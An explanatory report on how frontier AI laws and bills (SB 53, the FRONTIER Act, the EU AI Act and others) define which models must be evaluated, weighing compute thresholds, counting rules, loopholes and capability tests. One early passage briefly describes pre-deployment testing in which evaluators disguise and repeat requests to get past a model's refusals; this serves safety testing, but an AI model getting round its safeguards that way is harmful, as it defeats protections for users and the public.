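# Defining which frontier AI systems must be evaluated before deployment

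## What a coverage definition does, and which laws and bills contain one

Since 2023, several governments have written rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exist at a given time. Some rules require developers to publish a safety plan or report accidents. Others, most of them still bills, would keep a system off the market until its developer or an outside body had tested it for dangerous abilities. Each law or bill needs a coverage definition, which specifies the models and companies its duties apply to. The wording of this definition determines whether a law applies to a handful of companies or several hundred, and whether a developer can know its duties before it starts to build a model or only once customers are using it.

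### Foundation models, training and evaluation

The systems in question are foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on broad data, that are general in their output, and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The same model may draft letters, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, stresses how much data and computing power foundation models consume and calls the most capable of them frontier models. "Most capable" is too loose for a statute, so legal texts define a frontier model as a foundation model that meets the law's own test for the most advanced class, most often an amount of computing.

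A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. At the start the numbers are random and the output is noise. During training, computers feed the model text or images, compare its prediction with what actually comes next in the data, and shift each parameter slightly so that the next prediction lands closer. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of material. Every step consists of additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into training a model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip.)

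The thresholds in current laws are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while a data centre with 100,000 such chips running continuously would take under twelve days. Thresholds of this size cover only a small class of AI systems, mainly because few organisations can buy or rent that much hardware.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system for dangerous capabilities and safeguard failures before release. Testers usually start with capabilities. They ask the model questions that only a specialist could answer, for instance about handling pathogens, or have it find and exploit a software flaw in a closed computer network. Sometimes they compare how far novices get with a task with and without the model's help. Testers then check the safeguards. Most commercial models refuse certain requests, so testers disguise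 those requests, rephrase them and repeat them, and count how often the model complies. They may also ask the developer for a version without refusals, because they learn little about what a model can do when it declines to answer.

The developer, a government institute or a private firm can run these tests. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested models before release. Bommasani and colleagues consider it an open question which evaluations deserve trust, and they suggest the institutes' work as a possible guide. People who commented on a draft of their study complained that evaluators lack common standards and often struggle to get access to the models.

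### Why the law needs a stand-in for danger

A legislature that wants dangerous models tested has to base the duty to test on some fact that the developer and the regulator can establish without knowing how dangerous the model is. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, for example, is what the test is supposed to find out. If the law required tests only for dangerous models, a developer would not know whether it had to test a model until it had done so. The least careful developer would also have the best excuse, because it could say that it had run no test, knew of no danger, and therefore had no duty to test.

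Legislatures use thresholds to decide which AI systems a law covers. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in older fields of law. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely. A business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue falls below one of the tests for whether federal law requires it to keep wage records.

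For AI, it matters a great deal when the quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, since it has to budget for the chips. Evaluation results are available only once the model exists, and the number of users is known only after release. Bommasani and colleagues call the point when the quantity becomes known the determination time. They give the example of a rule on how developers handle training data. A developer that discovers after release that the rule covered it can no longer comply. They add two practical conditions. People must agree on how to measure the quantity, and someone other than the developer should be able to check it. The second condition comes from experience in New York, where an earlier AI rule left companies to judge for themselves whether it covered them, and as a result many did nothing.

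Quantities that can be measured and checked early are rarely the ones a legislature cares about. The number of operations used to train a model is at best a sign of what it may be able to do. Danger also rises gradually, so a model just under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is hardly safer than one just over it.

### Two kinds of error and their price

A stand-in for risk can be over-inclusive, covering systems that do not pose the risk, or under-inclusive, missing systems that do. Lowering a threshold reduces under-inclusion and increases over-inclusion, and raising it does the reverse. Over-inclusion burdens developers of harmless models and their customers, while under-inclusion leaves the public exposed to the risk.

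How much over-inclusion a legislature should accept depends on how much the duty costs. Suppose, with invented figures, a law covers the ten largest models of a given year, and a lower threshold would add thirty more. One of the thirty is dangerous, but nobody knows which. Without the duty, its expected damage is $500 million.

Suppose a duty to publish a safety report costs $200,000 per model and prevents a tenth of the damage by drawing outside attention to problems. Extending it to all thirty models costs $6 million and prevents $50 million of harm, so the wider class is clearly worth having. If the duty instead bars release until a reviewer has finished, delay and testing cost $20 million per model, and the review prevents four-fifths of the damage. Extending the bar to the same thirty models costs $600 million and prevents $400 million of harm, so the wider class now costs more than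 it saves, even though the models and the danger are the same.

The general rule is short. Let p be the share of dangerous models in the group that a lower threshold would add, c the cost of the duty per model, and B the damage that the duty prevents for each dangerous model it reaches. Widening the class pays when

p × B > c, or equivalently p > c/B.

In the example, p is 1/30, or 3.3 percent, which is above c/B for the report (0.4 percent) but below c/B for the bar on release (5 percent). A costlier duty therefore calls for a class in which a larger share of the models are dangerous, which usually means a narrower class.

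The argument depends on the ratio of cost to protection, a condition that people who use it tend to leave out. In the example, the bar costs a hundred times as much as the report but prevents only eight times as much damage. If the expected damage were $1 billion, extending the bar to the thirty additional models would still cost $600 million but would prevent $800 million in damage, so the wider class would be worth its cost. Someone who expects very large harms from AI can therefore consistently support both a strict duty and a wide class.

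The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would place heavier duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer above the compute threshold would publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a risk framework and undergo yearly audits, and only the very largest would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their risk controls continuously. The harshest measure, an order to suspend a model, would not depend on the developer's size. The Secretary of Commerce would issue it for a particular model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This avoids most over-inclusion, but it means waiting until someone has evidence. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defended the narrow scope in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte,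 Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying the bill would reach a "handful of companies" and leave startups alone.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose a much harsher duty on a wider class of systems. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version would bar developers from training covered systems or releasing new ones until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The class would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. In the terms of the example, such a bill makes sense only to someone who puts B very high. Much of the disagreement over how wide the class should be is about the size of the harm.

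### The kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues group the quantities a legislature could use in a coverage definition by whether they describe the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its effect on the public.

A developer-level threshold is based on a characteristic of the company, such as its revenue or number of employees. US workplace-safety law, for example, exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records. Such thresholds can spare small firms that may lack the staff to comply. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic developer-level thresholds for frontier AI, because a company with few employees can build a very influential model, and a very large company in another industry may only be experimenting with the technology.

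Cost-level thresholds measure what went into the model, in money, data, energy or computation. One parallel is the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit for any plant that emits, or could emit, at least 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Training compute is a cost-level measure, as is the $100 million training cost in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Compute is known early, and companies that run data centres can help to verify it, but its link to risk is weaker. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not rely on it alone. It may work best as a simple first filter to identify developers that deserve a closer look.

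A model-level threshold depends on what the finished model can do, such as how well it finds vulnerabilities in software. Regulators take the same approach to children's products, which laboratories test for accessible parts containing more than 100 parts per million of lead. Impact-level thresholds count users or dependent businesses. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues find both approaches promising because they are the most closely tied to the harms that safety law aims to prevent. Both also have practical problems. For most dangerous capabilities, AI evaluators have no agreed measurement comparable to the laboratory test for lead, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it.

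Their main advice is to start from the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect startups can exempt companies below a certain size, while one worried about misuse of a particular ability should look at test results for that ability. They also doubt that any single measure is enough, and cite the EU AI Act, which uses a compute threshold by default but lets the regulator consider other criteria, including capability tests and the number of business users.

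Using compute as a first filter avoids the circularity described above. Compute determines who must test, and the test results determine who must do more. Over-inclusion is then less of a burden, because testing is the only duty that applies to every covered developer. The filter does not reduce under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the compute threshold never reaches the test that would have exposed it.

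### The laws, orders and bills

The table lists the main instruments and their status in December 2026. The effective dates of the three state laws come from Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the duties in these three laws in more detail and finds the laws broadly alike.

| Instrument | Date | Status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
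| Executive Order 14110 (US) | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers report large training runs and safety-test results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework; developers report critical incidents |
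| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 | Much as in California, plus a register of large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Developers may share models with the government before release for security testing |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Bill, not enacted | No deployment unless the developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme |
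| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | July 2026 | Bill, not enacted; under revision | Model reports, audits and outside assessment, rising with developer size; emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 | September 2026 | Bills, not enacted | Halt to advanced development until a new department has set rules; ban on superintelligence |

Two more federal proposals, the American AI Security Act and a bill by Senate Democrats to create an AI Safety Board, have not become law either.

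No instrument in force requires official approval before a developer releases a model. The EU AI Act comes closest because it requires evaluation, but the developer is responsible for carrying it out and needs no licence. The American state laws require publication and reporting, and Illinois also requires an audit. All federal measures in force are voluntary, and The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. The duties that would make covering too many models a heavy burden exist only in bills. Legislators have so far chosen their thresholds for light duties, and a threshold that works tolerably for requiring a published report may be a poor one for barring release.

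### Congress in December 2026

The United States has no federal frontier AI statute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described comprehensive federal legislation as absent on 2 December. The most developed bill is probably the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. They then split up the draft and introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

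*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities elected in the November midterms at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress convenes in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce every federal bill in the table. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also lists several proposals that members plan to introduce, including one that would require a means of shutting AI systems down.

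A Democratic majority alone does not guarantee a law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every seat is filled and every member votes. The White House has already opposed a fairly mild state bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act, built around published safety plans and incident reports, died in the state senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

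Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would widen incident reporting, change the bill's effect on state law, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not been published.

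The change on state law affects which developers can be covered. The July bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office describes this ban as covering AI developers in general, while the bill's own duties fall only on those above its compute threshold. Read literally, a developer outside the federal definition would owe nothing under the new federal law, and no state could impose new rules on it in those areas. The November outline would let more protective state laws stand, so a state could in principle cover developers that Congress left out, provided that a law covering a wider class of developers counts as "more protective". That will depend on the wording of the full bill.

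## Training compute: how it is counted and how well it picks out dangerous models

Most of the laws and bills above use a training compute threshold, either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, as their first test. Whether that threshold catches the right models depends on which operations a developer must count and how closely the total tracks the model's capabilities.

### Two ways to estimate the total

For a language model, engineers usually estimate training compute as

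C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The factor of 6 is there because the computer performs about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

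A model that uses a trillion (10^12) parameters on every token therefore needs 6 × 10^12 operations per token. It reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters form groups called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through a few of them. P must therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. A model with about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, needs 2.94 × 10^11 operations per token and would reach 10^26 only after about 340 trillion tokens. A regulator who used the total for P would overstate the model's compute about twentyfold.

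Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that no policy at the time specified how developers should treat mixture-of-experts models, and recommended counting the training of every expert. Adding up the operations actually performed during training largely does this already, because tokens reach all the experts over a whole run and the total includes each expert's share of the work.

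The other method starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) gives it in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed they achieve on average. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold. This method also works where nobody can easily state the number of tokens.

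A developer in the EU may use either method if, in its own best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the threshold. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic does not lower the count. The guidelines are not binding, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (*EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, 2025). The definitions in the two American texts set no estimation method or margin of error.

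### What goes into the total

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, and California's law SB 53, whose definitions the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, use almost the same words. Both count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

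The two texts differ in the catch-all phrase that follows. SB 53 adds "other material modifications" and leaves the phrase undefined, so a court would probably give it its ordinary meaning. The FRONTIER Act adds any "other substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", for example adding a feature or releasing the weights. Such changes take little or no training compute. A developer that enlarged a model and trained the new parts without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could argue that the bill does not count that training. The definition is also circular, because a substantial modification is a change to a frontier model, but the counting rule uses the term to determine whether a model is a frontier model. Using SB 53's wording would fix both problems.

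SB 53 and the federal bill also differ on when a developer is covered. SB 53 covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. The federal bill covers one that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it doesn't mention intention, and it defines a frontier model in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer a third of the way through a run intended to cross the threshold is clearly covered by the California law but could dispute whether the federal bill applies.

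The European rules are much more detailed. Their general principle is that a developer should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

| Type of compute | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | European Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other changes to the model | Only a "substantial modification", which means a change in deployment | Yes, if "material" | Yes, if they add to capability |
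| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Only through the "preceding" model | Only through the "preceding" model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Silent | Silent | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Silent | Silent | No |
| Failed experiments | Silent | Silent | No |
| Training a larger model that then teaches this one | Silent | Silent | No |
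| Training separate models that score answers | Silent | Silent | No |
| Safety tests | Silent | Silent | No |

Synthetic data is text generated by a model and used to train that model or another one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission wants all 100 counted, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training. It also has a model with 200 billion parameters generate 5 trillion tokens, and keeps a tenth of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token, so the whole batch takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Counting only the tokens it kept would give 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

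If the developer had thrown away the entire batch as a failed experiment, none of it would count, because a failure improves the model only through what people learn from it. An abandoned training run is presumably excluded too, unless the developer starts the next run from its half-trained weights. The rule is logical, but the developer's own notes will usually be the only evidence of which samples belonged to a failed experiment and which to a selection.

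Some companies object to counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this compute has no direct connection with the data in the final training mixture. The objection has some merit for a company that generates data for many models and would have to divide the compute among them. But excluding this compute would give developers a reason to move work from training into data generation, where it would no longer be counted.

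### From operations to danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the most systematic defence of compute. It names six useful properties: compute is a sign of risk, cheap for a developer to measure, known early, hard to reduce without making the model worse, checkable by outsiders, and tied to the money spent on training. Only the first property concerns danger, while the rest concern whether a regulator can work with the number.

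More training compute can make a model more dangerous by making it more capable. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the actual data, falls as compute rises. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a scaling law in which ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 29 percent. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

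None of these connections is tight, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk. For example, if the correlation were 0.8 at each of the three steps, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, add to the uncertainty.

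Hooker disputes the step in this chain from loss to practical ability. She argues that scaling laws predict loss, but a legislature needs to know when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability, and predictions of that kind have a poor record. Some abilities improve erratically as models grow. Researchers also often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models, since every data point is an expensive training run. She grants that the quality of generated computer code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute. She adds that no legislature has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

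She also points to small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scores higher than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent within two years. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, a research group at the model developer Cohere, and one of her examples of a strong small model is Cohere's. Cohere also based a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay. Her ties to Cohere are no reason to dismiss the examples, since anyone can check them, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

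Hooker's comparisons use parameter counts, but a small model can be trained with a lot of compute. Among the models whose figures the European Commission lists, one with 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another, more than six times as large, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and used only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Hooker herself also says that only a handful of models would have crossed even the EU threshold when she wrote. Her comparisons therefore show mainly that compute ranks models poorly far below the thresholds, not that a model trained with little compute can match the leading ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, replied that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, however less advanced models compared.

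### Reasoning models and compute spent in use

That reply has since become weaker. Developers now use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute went into leading models, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If so, a threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the more capable model, although a threshold well below both would have covered both. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using compute to rank models by danger than against using it as a coarse filter. It is also a reason for legislators not to set the filter close to the compute used for the largest model of the day.

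Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the law should count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run on broad data. Fine-tuning, they wrote, usually took around 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Scaling laws described only pre-training, and developers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring the compute again each time would be tedious. Those were reasonable grounds in 2024. But once a developer relies on reinforcement learning for a large part of a model's ability, counting only pre-training leaves out part of what made the model capable, so the American and European texts were right to include later training as well.

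None of them includes inference compute, the operations a model performs when someone uses it. A user can have a model generate a hundred answers and pick the best, let it reason for longer, or give it whole books to consult. Hooker notes that someone could place sensitive biological data in the model's input after release, which adds nothing to its training compute. She cites research, as do Heim and Koessler, estimating that improvements after pre-training can yield the same gain as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

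Hooker concludes from the figure that the threshold measures the wrong thing. Heim and Koessler reply that a regulator can set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, because such improvements are unlikely to make a model more capable than rivals with orders of magnitude more pre-training. That margin may be too small for some tasks. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can substitute for roughly 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Hooker found programming to be the ability most predictable from training compute, but it is also among the abilities for which a user can most easily substitute inference compute for training compute.

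Cost limits this to some extent. A company with millions of customers cannot afford a thousandfold increase in the cost of every answer. But an attacker looking for one serious software flaw needs only a few good answers and may be willing to pay for them. The statutes are about rare disasters, so a cost limit that applies mainly to mass-market products is less reassuring than it first seems.

### Loopholes and proposed repairs

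Pistillo and Villalobos examined how a developer could stay under a threshold and still obtain a more capable model. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was in force, and later texts have closed some of the gaps they found.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way around a compute threshold. The executive order did not say whether fine-tuning compute counted, so a developer could have stopped training just short of 10^26 operations, fine-tuned the model heavily and stayed outside the rule. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning compute only if the starting model was already above the threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count all of it.

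Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed a narrower rule that counts fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose that figure because, on their scaling curve, 14.4 percent more compute lowers the loss by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. Below 15 percent, they argued, fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and another 12 percent of fine-tuning totals 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 covers this model because it counts the fine-tuning, which the 15 percent rule would ignore. The narrower rule would spare regulators much tracking, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. For companies that modify someone else's model, the European Commission's *General FAQ*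 sets the threshold at a third of the original compute.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with less compute. The reduction varies widely. In one experiment the best students matched ordinary models with 60 percent less compute, while another team distilled a model from Llama 2 with 50 times less. Pistillo and Villalobos put the reduction at up to about ten times. They find similar reductions for two related reinforcement learning techniques that use an already trained system to speed up the training of a new one.

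They describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model that falls below. Under the wording of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, this company would still be a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model. But the federal bill requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover only their frontier models, and the student is not one. If a different company distils the student from the teacher's published answers, the student creates no duties for that company. The European guidelines count the operations a teacher performs to generate private training data, but not the far larger number used to train the teacher.

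One proposed rule would cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold. Another would divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Pistillo and Villalobos thought either rule manageable, since fewer than 40 organisations had then trained a model above 10^24. The first rule is more precise because it is based on where the student's ability came from, although an outsider may find it hard to prove the source of the student's training data. The second treats the largest plausible compute saving as typical, so it would cover many models that gained far less from distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation and inference among the gaps in current thresholds.

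Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a finished model and then training the larger model. It saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute needed to train a new model of the same quality, so an expanded model can stay below a threshold that an equally good new model would exceed. Counting the compute from all stages together solves part of this problem, because the total can exceed the threshold even when each stage stays below it. The European guidelines expressly provide for this, and California's "material modifications" probably do too, while the FRONTIER Act's faulty definition leaves room for dispute. The rest of the problem comes from a real gain in efficiency, which no counting rule can remove. The proposed fix is to lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 for a cautious regulator.

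Pistillo and Villalobos would convert inference above a model's normal level into equivalent training compute. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP has a normal inference level of around 10^11 operations. Using 10^14 exceeds that by three orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model would count as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. They admit that this would be hard to enforce for mathematics and programming, where hundreds of small models could qualify. A more basic difficulty is that the user often decides how much inference to run after release, and the developer of a downloadable model may never find out. The conversion would therefore give up one of the main advantages of training compute, which is that a developer knows the number before anyone uses the model.

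These loopholes all concern a single model, but Hooker observes that many products chain several models together or give them tools, and that the combination can do more than any part. A company could build a capable system from models that were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and neither American definition has a rule for adding up their training compute.

### Who can check the count

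Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders can verify compute without learning a developer's secrets, because the company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. They also play down disputes over how to count compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so a 30 percent error equals little more than two months of growth. That is a fair answer for the class of models as a whole, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is near the threshold.

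A data centre's owner can independently verify a developer's training compute only if the developer rents the facility, and several of the largest developers train in their own data centres. The public can't calculate the figure with the first formula either, because it requires the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, and developers of closed models rarely disclose either number. There are no dependable public estimates for the closed models of 2026, so a regulator checking whether one has crossed 10^26 has to start from the developer's records.

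The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the European Commission's research centre, treats checking both declared and undeclared training runs as an open problem. The Commission can at least demand documents, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its requests for information with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also document the assumptions behind their estimates, so an inspector can examine them. A law that adopts the threshold without this documentation duty relies heavily on the developer's good faith, especially for synthetic data and discarded work, which leave no trace in the finished model.

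### SB 1047's price test and the veto

Training compute is also a proxy for the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and for 10^25 about $7 million, excluding salaries and experiments. They consider this an advantage of a compute threshold, since it spares startups and universities. The threshold will protect them less as chips get cheaper, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

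SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, set a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered a model if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the compute cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. It also covered any version of a covered model that someone had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have cost $70 million and would not have been covered. The cost threshold would have put the effective limit at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that limit would have risen whenever chip prices fell.

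A price test keeps the burden on companies that can bear it, but as chips get cheaper, it would exempt models that are no safer than those it once covered. An earlier draft of the bill guarded against this by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause, which the final version dropped, would have covered efficient and distilled models too, but it would have made coverage depend on a forecast of test results.

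Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether cost and the number of computations should determine who is regulated, or whether California should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

Biological models provide good evidence for his objection. Heim and Koessler report that specialised tools for predicting protein structure need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters more to their ability. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover such tools with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker names one that had already used six times that much compute without any clear increase in danger, and notes that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have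 no such threshold and cover only models designed for general output, so they exclude a narrow tool however dangerous it is. Heim and Koessler accept that compute thresholds will miss some risky models of this kind and would leave them partly to other laws.

The governor's alternative, however, has the circularity described earlier, because a state that wants to evaluate actual risks must still decide whose models to evaluate. Heim and Koessler reply that compute should be used only for this decision, as a first filter. They accuse Hooker of overlooking this use and misdescribing the laws that already use compute this way. Bommasani and colleagues also see compute as a first filter, and they advise legislators to include a way to replace the measure itself if it stops working. SB 53 kept the figure of 10^26 and dropped the price test.

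Heim and Koessler would use a crude measure such as training compute to trigger cheap and reversible requirements, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and reserve costly or irreversible ones for measures that track risk more closely. They allow a few early precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would temporarily stop a company from releasing a model solely because its training exceeded 10^25 operations. Such a rule needs a separate justification, because the argument for using compute as a first filter does not support it.

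## Capability: defining a frontier system by what it can do

A capability definition depends on what the finished model can do rather than on how much compute was used to train it. This is closer to what Governor Newsom asked for in his veto message. An absolute definition covers any model that can give a specified kind of dangerous help, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A relative definition covers any model that performs close to the best current models. Under designation, an official body decides which models are covered, usually by applying criteria set in law.

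As the technology advances, these forms of definition cover increasingly different sets of models. Once cheap models can plan a serious cyberattack, an absolute definition covers all of them, perhaps hundreds, and keeps covering them as they age. A relative definition drops the older ones, and designation leaves the choice to officials. In each case, capability indicates danger only indirectly, because harm also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

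### Relative definitions: a year behind the best

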